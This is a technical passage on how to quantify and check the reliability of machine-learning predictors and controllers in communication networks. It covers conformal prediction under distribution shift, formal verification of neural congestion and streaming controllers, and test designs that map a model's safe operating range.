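The guarantee also averages over the new cases. Suppose 90% of an operator's cases are normal and 10% are overloads, and the intervals cover 95% of the normal cases but 45% of the overloads. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. But overloads account for 55% of the misses, so the intervals are least reliable during overloads, when the operator most needs them. The basic algorithm tends to produce this pattern because it gives every interval the same width, even though errors are usually larger under heavy load.

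No useful method can give the stronger guarantee of 90% coverage at every input without further assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews the impossibility results, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove one for continuous inputs such as link load. Suppose a method guarantees coverage at every load for every possible data distribution. One such distribution is identical to the real one except that, at a load of exactly 73.2%, the delay is a million milliseconds. That exact load almost certainly does not appear in the calibration data, so the data would look the same under either distribution. To keep its guarantee, the method must include a million milliseconds in its interval at that load, and by the same argument it must include every other value. The proof shows that the interval has infinite length with probability at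 least 1 − α.

### Grouped and locally weighted intervals

A less ambitious guarantee is possible if the engineer divides the inputs into groups in advance, such as normal load and overload, and runs the algorithm separately in each. Cases within a group are still exchangeable, so the coverage is at least 1 − α in each group.

Calibrating each group separately requires more data. If 200 calibration cases include 20 overloads, the 19th smallest of those 20 errors sets the overload interval, and the standard deviation of its coverage is about 6 points. For 99% coverage in overloads, the operator needs 99 overload cases, or roughly 1,000 cases in total if they are collected at random. Ten load bands, five packet sizes and four link speeds make 200 groups, which would need 19,800 cases for 99% coverage in each. The extra overload cases would have to come from a testbed or a simulator.

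Locally weighted intervals vary in width from input to input without fixed groups. One version divides each calibration error by a spread σ(x) that the model predicts for that input, and the interval becomes ŷ ± qσ(x). If q is 1.5, an input with a predicted spread of 3 ms gets ±4.5 ms and one with 12 ms gets ±18 ms. Another version trains a model to predict a low and a high percentile, then widens or narrows the interval by the same calibrated amount at each end. The proof covers both versions because it holds for any score that the engineer fixes before calibration, but the guarantee is again only an average.

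The scaled version needs a second output or model to estimate the spread, and it only helps if that spread tracks the errors. For the five straight-line queue models in the previous section, the standard deviation between models at 95% load was 0.13 service times while the error was about 16, so q would have to be about 125 for the interval to reach the true delay.

A third version keeps the errors unchanged but gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new input. This takes time because each prediction requires computing the distance to every calibration case. Gohil and colleagues measured about 500 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 calibration cases in their storage task, where a typical request takes about 100 microseconds. With only 100 cases, the system classified 99.84% of requests as uncertain, so the estimate no longer separated good predictions from bad ones.

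### What breaks under distribution shift

If conditions change after calibration, the new error is no longer equally likely to have every rank, so the coverage proof fails. One measure of the change is the total variation distance ρ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to deciding when a solver can stop, proves that coverage is still at least 1 − α − ρ.

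In the earlier example, suppose the share of overloads rises from 10% to 30% and nothing else changes. Then ρ is 0.2 and the bound is 70%. The actual coverage is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%, so the bound is correct but 10 percentage points too low. It is also hard to use, since operators rarely know ρ. For a model calibrated in a simulator and used on real routers, ρ could be close to 1, which would make the bound useless.

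*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when control policies use the intervals, their behaviour may change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the coverage guarantee. A closed-loop routing program has a similar problem even on an unchanged network. With 1,000 candidate configurations and 90% coverage, about 100 have a true delay outside their interval. The program tends to select configurations whose delay the model underestimates, so the 90% applies to a typical candidate but not to the selected one.

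### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where some inputs become more or less common but the distribution of the outcome for any given input stays the same. For example, heavy load might become more frequent while the distribution of delay at each load stays the same.

Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration case and the new input a weight w(x), the likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability density under the new conditions divided by its density under the old ones. It divides all n + 1 weights by their sum, then adds up the weights of the calibration errors, from the smallest error to the largest, until the total reaches 1 − α. The error at which this happens is q. The new input's weight is assigned to an infinite error, so if its normalized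 weight exceeds α, the interval is infinite.

In the example where overloads rise from 10% to 30%, each normal case has a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and each overload a weight of 3. The large overload errors then count for more, so the interval widens. Uneven weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 69 for 90 normal cases and 10 overloads.

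Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test cases in favour of certain inputs, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Under the shift, weighted intervals covered 90.8% of cases with the true ratio and 91.0% with a ratio estimated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Coverage varied more from split to split under the shift because the effective sample was smaller.

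The result is encouraging, but this was an easy case, with five input variables and a ratio that the researchers had designed themselves. The theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α under the new conditions if three things are true:

- The shift affects only the inputs.
- The engineer knows the ratio exactly.
- The calibration distribution includes every kind of input that can occur under the new conditions.

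Estimating the ratio requires inputs from the new conditions, which an operator can often collect, but no measured delays. However, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the ratio is high-dimensional and needs a good approximation, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) still lists an estimate of it as a requirement. The distance weights of Gohil and colleagues are not likelihood ratios, so this theorem does not cover them.

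The first condition is the most doubtful for a network operator. New router software can change the delay at a given load, and so can burstier traffic if the model's inputs do not include burstiness. The queue model trained and calibrated only on loads up to 50% fails the third condition, because reweighting its errors at light loads cannot show its error at 95% load.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

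Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the data, but it needs the true value after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value that changes after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a 10% target miss rate, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next interval, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. The value stays level on average when one interval in ten misses.

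The proof is short. After T predictions, the working value equals its starting value plus γ times (αT − the number of misses). The working value can never leave the range from 0 to 1 by more than γ. Below 0 the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss, and above 1 it returns an empty one, which always misses. The number of misses can therefore differ from αT by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ. With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, this bound is 181 for any data.

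The guarantee applies to the long-run miss rate. After 100,000 predictions the rate is within 0.2 percentage points of the 10% target, but after 1,000 the guarantee allows up to 281 misses instead of 100. At one prediction every five minutes, it takes about two months to guarantee a rate within one point of the target. The guarantee holds even when the operator's own actions change the data, so an operator who updates the intervals only on configurations that go into service gets the target long-run coverage for those configurations. It does not extend to the candidates that the program rejects, because nobody measures their delays.

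A method can also achieve its long-run coverage while giving useless intervals. Starting from 0.1, the working value falls below 0 after 23 misses in a row, and the interval becomes infinite. If the errors in predicting delay then stay larger than every error in the calibration set, the method eventually gives infinite intervals about nine times in ten and misses the rest of the time. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly re-estimating the model's scores with recent data, which should prevent this if the new conditions last long enough.

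In their experiment on stock-price volatility, Gibbs and Candès calculated coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The fixed method clearly failed on four of 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed near 90% on all 12. They also proved a result about shorter periods. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) argues that this result depends on three unrealistic assumptions: the amount of shift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and the predictor is never retrained. The paper proves a short-term bound without these assumptions, but turning that bound into a statement about coverage requires the errors to have a smooth distribution.

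Most later versions are designed to adapt faster while keeping the long-run guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method computes past errors but keeps the same update rule, so the same proof applies.

Tight long-run control makes intervals less accurate when the data are stable. Over a million predictions, perfect 90% intervals would miss about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300. The rule above keeps the count within 181 of 100,000, so it must sometimes make the intervals too wide or too narrow to correct the count. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out when this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They require the miss rate after T predictions to be within a constant times T^(−β) of the target, where a larger β means tighter control. For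 β up to ½, a single method can satisfy the requirement on any data and still match split conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor. Above ½, every method loses accuracy on stable data. Their method uses ordinary split conformal intervals and overrides them only when the count is about to exceed its limit. Adaptive inference with a constant step size corresponds to β = 1, where the loss is greatest.

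### Conformal risk control

All of these methods count misses, so a delay 1 ms above the interval counts the same as one 500 ms above it. Conformal risk control limits the expected value of a loss the operator chooses, such as how many milliseconds the delay is above the predicted upper limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the split conformal guarantee in a form that extends to such losses.

Let λ be the margin that the operator adds to each prediction, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i. The loss must lie between 0 and a maximum B, and a larger margin must never increase it. For a tolerable average loss a, the method uses the smallest λ that satisfies

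(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most a. The rule uses B in place of the unknown loss on the new case, and B is at least as large as that loss, so the chosen margin is at least as large as the one the operator would choose if the new loss were known. At that smaller margin, the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most a, and by exchangeability the new case's expected loss equals the expected value of that average. Widening the margin to the chosen one cannot raise the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, then B = 1 and the rule reduces to split conformal prediction. With n = 99 and a = 0.1, it allows nine misses on the calibration set, which again selects the 90th error.

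Suppose an operator wants the average excess delay to be at most 1 ms and caps the loss at 50 ms. With 99 calibration cases, the rule gives the smallest margin at which their capped excess delays total at most 100 − 50 = 50 ms. With 49 cases the total must be zero, and with fewer no margin satisfies the rule. With 999 cases the total can be 950 ms, an average of about 0.95 ms, which is close to the 1 ms target. A higher cap counts more of the harm from extreme delays but requires more data.

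The guarantee still holds only on average and requires exchangeability. If the excess averages 10 ms during overloads, which make up a tenth of cases, and is zero otherwise, the overall average is 1 ms and the operator's condition holds. The rule also cannot directly limit the cost of spare capacity, because that cost grows with the margin.

An operator with fixed spare capacity may need to choose the size of the prediction set first, rather than the coverage level. The size might be the number of beam directions that a base station has time to try. In *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fix this size and then use calibration data to estimate how often the true value will fall outside the set.

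## Formal verification over a range of inputs

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average, for cases that resemble the calibration data. Formal verification proves that a neural network has a given property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that appear in no dataset. The proof is about the network's output and uses no measurements, so it cannot by itself show that a prediction is accurate.

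### A verification query

A verification query has three parts: a trained neural network, a range for each input, and a property that the output should have. A program called a verifier searches these ranges for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the property. It returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

Take a toy delay predictor for a route over two links. Its inputs are the loads a and b on the links, each between 0 and 1. The first layer has two ReLUs, and the second combines them into a predicted delay y in milliseconds:

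h₁ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

y = 1 + 4h₁ + 2h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 4 ms. Full load on both links gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 5, so a = b = 1 is a counterexample. Trying inputs one by one cannot prove that y never exceeds 6 ms, because there are infinitely many inputs. But each of the two ReLUs is either on or off, which gives four cases, and in each case y is a linear function of the loads.

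| Case | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| a + b ≥ 1 and a ≥ b (both on) | 6a + 2b − 3 | 5, at a = b = 1 |
| a + b ≥ 1 and a ≤ b (only h₁ on) | 4a + 4b − 3 | 5, at a = b = 1 |
| a + b ≤ 1 and a ≥ b (only h₂ on) | 1 + 2a − 2b | 3, at a = 1, b = 0 |
| a + b ≤ 1 and a ≤ b (both off) | 1 | 1 |

A linear function on a region with straight edges is largest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. The largest value is 5 ms, so the 6 ms limit holds for every pair of loads.

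The number of cases can double with each ReLU. A network with 48 ReLUs has up to 2⁴⁸ cases, or about 280 trillion. Verifiers such as Marabou rule out many cases at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all such queries efficiently.

A faster method tracks only the smallest and largest value that each number in the network can take. In the toy network, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds y between 1 and 7. The 6 ms limit holds, but this bound is too loose to prove it because the method does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1. Splitting the range of b at 0.5 proves the limit. If b is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and y is at most 5. If b is at least 0.5, then h₂ is at most 0.5 and y is at most 6. This interval method never certifies a false property, but it can fail to certify a true one.

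The proof is correct, but the toy predictor is wrong, because the delay of a real queue grows without limit as its load approaches 100%. To prove a bound on the error, the verifier would need a formula for the true delay. The M/M/1 queue has one, so an engineer could prove that the straight-line predictor from the first section stays within 10% of the true delay at loads from 50% to 65%. Real networks have no such formula, so verification there checks properties that any sensible output should have.

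### Aurora over runs of any length

Most verification work on communication networks concerns controllers, which choose an action, rather than predictors. A common test case is Aurora, a neural network that sets how fast a sender transmits. After each rate change, Aurora receives three numbers: how quickly delay is rising, the ratio of recent delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of the sending rate to the rate at which data arrives. The version described here takes these numbers for the last ten decisions, 30 inputs in all, and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it.

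Each decision affects the next inputs, so a useful property has to hold over a whole run. An earlier tool, whiRL 1.0, checked runs up to a fixed number of steps, so it could find violations but could not rule them out in longer runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents its successor, whiRL 2.0, which uses k-induction. To prove that the rate eventually rises, the tool checks whether k steps in a row without a rise are possible, starting from any state. If the verifier proves there is no such sequence, the rate rises at least once in every k steps of every run, however long. If the verifier finds one, the result is inconclusive unless the sequence can occur in a real run. When the result is inconclusive, the tool tries a larger k.

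The researchers also examined Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next segment of a streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, the rate eventually rises | Proved with k = 2, in seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, the rate eventually falls | Proved with k = 5, in about 4.5 hours |
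| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate never falls | Fails |
| Pensieve | In good conditions, resolution rises before the video ends | Fails |
| Pensieve | In poor conditions, resolution falls before the video ends | Proved for downloads of 4 to 15 seconds per segment, in about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With no resources free, the system waits | Fails |

Both Aurora proofs hold for infinite runs, but the first property, "eventually rises", guarantees only that at least one of every two decisions raises the rate. A controller that alternated a 1% rise with a 5% cut would satisfy it, and its rate would still collapse. The third property would exclude such behaviour, but Aurora violates it. For this case, whiRL 2.0 uses binary search to find a limit on the size of a single cut, so an engineer knows how much one decision can lower the rate.

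The earlier tool had found individual counterexamples for DeepRM. The new tool proved that the fault is present at every level of resource use when all jobs in the queue are identical. In that case DeepRM always rates starting the second job higher than waiting, so the counterexamples were its normal behaviour rather than rare exceptions.

The researchers also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they scored about equally well, but the copies behaved differently outside that data. With heavy losses and little delay, some copies failed to cut their sending rate when, and only when, the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, the failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

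### Measuring disagreement over a whole range

*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement between separately trained models to select ones that will work outside the training conditions. Before deployment, the method finds the largest disagreement over an entire input range, whereas an ensemble compares its members on one input at a time. It assumes that correct models give similar outputs, while a model can be wrong in many ways.

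The engineer first trains an ensemble, keeps the members that do well in training conditions, and states the new input range Ψ. For each pair of models, the pairwise disagreement threshold is the smallest α such that

|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| ≤ α for every x in Ψ

To find the threshold, the program joins the two models into one network that feeds the same input to both. The verifier checks whether any input in Ψ makes the outputs differ by at least a trial value. The first trial value is halfway between 0 and a maximum M that the engineer supplies. If such an input exists, the threshold lies in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. For M = 16 and a true threshold of 9.3, the trial values 8, 12, 10 and 9 give yes, no, no and yes, so four checks place the threshold between 9 and 10. Each further check halves that range.

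A model's disagreement score is the average of its thresholds with the other remaining models:

DS(Nᵢ) = (1 / (k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

where k is the number of models and PDT is the pairwise threshold. In each round, the program removes the 25% of models with the highest scores and recalculates the rest. It stops when the remaining scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds. The table shows one round with four invented models.

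| Model | Threshold with A, B, C, D | Score | Score after removing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | –, 1, 2, 9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1, –, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 2, 1, –, 10 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 9, 8, 10, – | 9.0 | – |

Recalculation matters because one outlier raises every other model's score.

For the Aurora test, the researchers trained more than 100 controllers on a single link with a starting rate of 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth, and kept 16 that performed well over 40,000 simulated episodes. The new range represented a link with a small buffer and a starting rate of up to eight times the bandwidth, so many packets were lost. Only seven of the 16 controllers performed well there. The method removed all nine that failed, starting with the four worst, and kept three of the seven good ones. Losing the other four does little harm if the operator needs only one. The removed controllers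 also scored poorly when the researchers drew inputs from the same range in different proportions.

The Aurora benchmark, including a second batch of agents trained for longer, took 24,000 queries, each run on one processor core with 2 GB of memory. All but 12 finished within the 12-hour time limit. The method also removed every failing model in three other benchmarks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, and adding two numbers.

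Searches that take less computation than verification nearly matched it on Aurora. Gradient ascent from a starting input found the same threshold as the verifier for 104 of 120 pairs of agents, and it left a failing agent in the final set under only one of three removal rules. On the pole and car tasks, it left failing models in the final set under all three rules. Sampling 1,000 random inputs also left failing models in some cases. Amir and colleagues conclude that verification is necessary. Their results support this for the pole and car tasks, but for Aurora an operator might reasonably start with the gradient search.

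The method proves how far the models can disagree. It does not prove that the surviving agents work, as the researchers acknowledge, and inferring correctness from agreement is an assumption. The Aurora result fits this assumption well, since the failing agents disagreed enough for the method to remove them even though they were in the majority. But the five straight-line queue models from the section on ensembles would pass. A verifier would prove that they never differ by more than 0.36 service times between 50% and 95% load, although all of them are wrong by about 16 service times at 95% load.

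### A verifier inside the training loop

If a finished model fails verification, the engineer can do little except train another one. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) made the verifier part of training in *C3*, a framework now called *Canopy*. They applied it to Orca, a neural controller that periodically adjusts the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in the network. A standard algorithm, TCP Cubic, calculates the window, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4.

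One version of Canopy is trained for good performance and another for robustness. The performance property requires that the window not grow if recent queueing delays are all in the top quarter of their range, and not shrink if they are all in the bottom quarter. The robustness property limits the change in the window to 1% when the measured delay is off by up to 5%.

At each training step, the verifier uses the interval method to bound the controller's possible outputs. A yes-or-no answer would give the training little guidance, so Canopy calculates the share of the output interval that satisfies the property. If the window could change by anything from −10 to +30 packets and must not shrink, the share is 30/40, or 0.75. This number enters the training reward:

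reward = (1 − λ) × Orca's own reward + λ × verified share

The best results came with λ = 0.25. Larger values reduced delay further but used less of the link's capacity.

In tests on 22 emulated links, four of which replayed recordings of real networks, Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's with small buffers and 29–78% lower with large ones. Its bandwidth use was slightly higher than Orca's with small buffers, but 7.5% lower on the recorded links with large buffers. Under 5% noise, bandwidth use fell by up to 18% for Orca and by at most 2% for the robust version of Canopy. Canopy trained more slowly, at 6.2 rounds per second instead of 29.6.

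The proofs cover only some time steps. The performance property was proved throughout the relevant delay range at 50–71% of steps, 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share. The robustness property was proved at 44–70%, against less than 5% for Orca. The controller may still behave well at the other steps, because the interval method can fail to prove a property that is true. Each proof also covers only one decision and varies only the queueing delay, keeping the other inputs at their current measured values. The lower delays are good evidence that verification can improve training, but an operator could not rely on the finished controller to satisfy the properties at every step.

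### Generating specifications from older algorithms

In all of these studies, an expert wrote the properties by hand. Hand-written properties tend to cover extreme cases, such as excellent or terrible conditions, because the right action is obvious in those cases. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) generates properties automatically from the algorithms that neural networks replace. Engineers have tested these algorithms in production for years. The paper's tool, SpecTRA, needs only the algorithms' recorded inputs and outputs, not their source code.

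SpecTRA looks for recorded inputs at which none of the older algorithms chooses certain outputs. For example, if one video algorithm chooses the lowest resolution and another the second lowest, the four higher ones are suspect. The tool groups similar inputs into boxes, with a lower and upper limit for each input variable, and assigns each box the set of outputs that the older algorithms chose there. Each box must contain a minimum share of these recorded inputs, all boxes together must cover most of them, and no box may allow too many outputs. Within these limits, SpecTRA makes the boxes as small as possible, since a large box would also restrict the network on inputs for which there are no records.

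The researchers generated specifications for video streaming and congestion control and used them to find previously unknown faults in leading neural models. They treat the specifications as guidance, because a neural network that always copied the older algorithms could not improve on them. A violation may therefore be a fault or an improvement, and someone has to decide which. Network calculus could serve a similar purpose for a delay predictor with less ambiguity, because a prediction above a worst-case bound proven with network calculus must be wrong if the bound's assumptions hold.

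### Properties that compare two inputs

A query about Aurora in excellent conditions covers a small corner of the possible inputs. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, check properties over much larger ranges by comparing the model's output at an input x with its output at a slightly changed input x + s:

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every x in the range and every allowed change s

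Here π is the controller, f measures the change in its output and d is a tolerance. A monotonicity property requires the output to move in the expected direction when an input changes. For example, more packet loss must never lead to a faster sending rate. A robustness property requires small changes in the inputs to cause only small changes in the output. An engineer can specify either property without knowing the best output for any input.

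A monotonicity check reveals a fault in the toy delay predictor. Raising a link's load should never lower the predicted delay, but with a = 0.5, raising b from 0 to 0.5 lowers it from 2 ms to 1 ms. The predictor satisfies the 6 ms limit, so checking that limit does not expose the error.

The tool diffRL puts two copies of the controller into one query. If the controller chooses from a list, such as Pensieve's six resolutions, diffRL creates a separate query for each forbidden pair of choices. It sends each query to up to three verifiers with a ten-minute limit. Using several verifiers helps because, for the larger of two Pensieve models, only one verifier finished in time on about 60% of the queries that got an answer.

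For Aurora, the three properties were that the direction of a rate change does not reverse after a small rise in the share of packets delivered, a small fall in delay, or small noise in all inputs. All three held when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range, but failed over the full range. The proven operating range is narrow because the model had nine inputs, so the proof covers only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the possible input combinations by volume. Live inputs may be concentrated in the middle, which would raise coverage in practice, but the unusual conditions that worry operators are more likely to fall outside the proven range.

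The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. On a lightly loaded network, changing its inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 blocks to 29. Random testing would probably have missed a jump that occurs over such a small range of inputs.

Zangooei and colleagues describe the properties they verify as safety checks that do not guarantee effectiveness, since a controller that always gives the same output would satisfy all of them. They also found that some Pensieve properties that held at one stage of training failed after more training. Because a proof applies to only one set of weights, an operator has to verify a model again after retraining it.

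### Stated ranges, model size and live networks

A proof applies only to inputs within its range. If the range consists of limits on each input, a program can check these at run time with two comparisons per input and switch to a fallback when one fails. Setting the limits is harder. Amir and colleagues note that setting Aurora's limits required networking expertise to translate levels of congestion into values of the 30 inputs. Limits that are too tight would trigger the fallback constantly, and limits that are too wide may make the property false or the verification query too slow.

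Model size is the other main constraint. Two Pensieve models with about 27,000 and 103,000 parameters got nearly the same reward in training, but the verifier left about 45% fewer queries unanswered for the smaller one. This suggests that operators who want proofs should train the smallest model that is accurate enough. Complete verifiers also work best with ReLUs and similar piecewise linear functions. The original Aurora uses a smooth function, the hyperbolic tangent, so Zangooei and colleagues verified a version retrained with ReLUs, and their proof does not apply to the original.

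Graph neural networks such as RouteNet would be even harder to verify. RouteNet updates the state of every link and every flow in each round of message passing, and a verifier would need a separate copy of the update network for each update. With 100 links, 500 flows and eight rounds, that is at least 4,800 copies. The whiRL 2.0 paper warns that copying a network to cover several steps can make the running time grow exponentially. A proof would also cover only the topology in the query, whereas these models are attractive because they work on new topologies.

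The verified systems are all research controllers tested in simulators or on emulated links. None is a predictor of delay, loss or optical signal quality, and there seems to be no published case of a formally verified predictor in an operator's live network.

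## How a controlled test maps an operating range

Formal verification cannot check a delay prediction against the true delay, but a controlled test can. The engineer sets up a network condition, runs the predictor on it, and records how far the prediction was from the delay that occurred. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the input axes, meaning the conditions that may affect the error.
2. Fix an error limit.
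3. Choose the test points.
4. Obtain the true value at each point from a simulator or a testbed.
5. Mark the region where the error stays within the limit.
6. State that region and the confidence in it.

### Axes, error limit and true values

Six axes are a reasonable start for a delay predictor: network size, link load, burstiness, link speed, queue policy (the rule for which waiting packet a router sends next) and link failures. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends stress tests for telemetry delay, the time that measurements take to reach the controller. A model that is accurate for the load it receives can still predict the wrong delay if that load measurement is five minutes old. An axis belongs in the test if it affects the error, even if it is not a model input.

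The error limit should follow from what the operator has promised its customers. Suppose the promise is an average delay of at most 20 ms, and a routing program accepts only configurations with a predicted delay of at most 18 ms. If predictions are never more than 10% below the true delay, the true delay is at most 18/0.9 = 20 ms, and the operator keeps the promise. Overestimates could have a looser limit, because they make the program reject good configurations but don't break the promise.

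A simulator can run almost any condition, but passing a simulated test shows only that the model agrees with the simulator. *RouteNet-Gauss* (2025) compared delays measured on a hardware testbed with delays from OMNeT++ and found that the two distributions did not overlap.

A simulator used for testing also needs to reproduce the spread of real delays, not just their average. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) compared a small wireless network with its digital twin. Their median round-trip times differed by only 1.8% (22.3 and 22.7 ms), but the middle 90% of values ran from 5.4 to 232.6 ms on the real network and from 20.8 to 26.8 ms on the twin. The two datasets cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an engineer who tested a predictor of worst-case delay against this twin could approve a model whose predictions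 are almost nine times too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends comparing a simulator's mean, spread and 95th percentile with real measurements before making any claim about reliability.

### What a run of passes proves

If a model misses the error limit in a fraction p of cases, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When this probability is at most 0.05, a run of n passes shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For p = 5%, 59 passes are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. The number needed is roughly 3/p, with 299 passes for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%.

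A plan that allows no failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests. The engineer can allow one failure, but must decide this before testing and then needs 93 tests for the 5% claim or 473 for the 1% claim. The model with a 1% failure rate has a 76% chance of passing the 93-test plan.

The result applies only to the mix of conditions that the engineer sampled. If 299 tests all pass but only six are overloads, the failure rate across the whole mix is below 1%. For overloads, six passes show only that the rate is below 39%.

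The tests also have to be independent, so 500 flows from one simulation run do not count as 500 tests, just as with the calibration flows in conformal prediction. A safer rule is to count the run as one test that passes only if every flow is within the limit. If a test fails and the engineer retrains the model or narrows the range, the claim has to be supported with new tests, because the old ones influenced that choice.

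### Where to place the tests

Any practical test leaves out most combinations of conditions. Ten levels on each of six axes make a million combinations. OMNeT++ needs roughly ten minutes to simulate a 50-node network, so testing each combination once would take one processor 19 years. A thousand processors would finish in a week, but they would need more than a year to run 59 tests per combination, and no operator has a thousand testbeds.

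An even grid shows the shape of the boundary well on one or two axes. With six axes, 729 tests allow only three levels per axis, such as loads of 10%, 50% and 90%. If the model passes at 50% and fails at 90%, the limit could be anywhere in between. With 729 random samples, the engineer tests 729 different loads and can apply the pass-count formula directly. But if the engineer samples every axis evenly, the result applies to a network that spends as much time at 90% load as at 30%, which few networks do.

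Sampling by expected use draws conditions as often as the operator expects to meet them. Software engineers call this distribution the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate the failure rate λᵢ in each cell, and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that an input falls there:

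λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ

On a toy classification problem with 62,500 cells, the average failure rate was 0.30% unweighted and 0.49% weighted by expected use, because errors clustered where inputs were common. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of axes, so Zhao and colleagues suggest testing the most-used cells until they cover, for example, 99% of expected use. They assume that the untested cells always fail, so an operator who reaches 99% coverage and finds no failures still has to assume a failure rate of 1%.

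An operator may have years of recorded network states but few measured delays to go with them. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) selects a small set of cases whose activations in the model's last hidden layer are distributed like those of all the records. In 20 experiments, this method needed about half as many labelled cases as random sampling to reach the same precision. It also worked for predicting steering angle, which is a numerical value like delay. Sampling more cases where the model's confidence was low was very efficient when the model suited the data. When the training labels had been corrupted, however, it gave estimates with about three to four times the variance of random sampling, so a model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to where to test it.

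Testing near the boundary is the quickest way to locate it. For example, an engineer might know that the straight-line queue model from the first section meets a 10% error limit at 50% load and fails it at 95%. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval places the boundary between 65.5% and 66.2% load after six tests, whereas a grid with the same resolution needs about 64. This method assumes that the model fails everywhere beyond the first failure, which is true of this queue but perhaps not of a neural network. It also doesn't measure the failure rate inside the range, so the engineer must follow it with random tests.

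### Searching for the worst input

An engineer can also treat the test as an optimisation problem and search for the input that produces the largest error. Most such work on networks concerns traffic engineering, which decides how much of each traffic demand to send over which path. The best routing can be computed, so a program can search for the demands that maximise the performance gap between the best routing and the system's routing.

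*Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* (2025) took a simple step in this direction by testing DOTE, a learned traffic-engineering system. On randomly sampled demands, DOTE kept congestion about as low as the paper's own method, which does not learn from past demands, but it did worse on the demands farthest from its average training demand. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues (2024) used a deliberate search and found that a state-of-the-art learned pipeline could perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its designers had reported.

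Evidence from older, non-learned methods suggests that such inputs can occur in real networks. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023) found gaps from about 2% to over 33% for one routing heuristic, depending on the network, and restricting the search to realistic demands reduced the gaps by less than 1%.

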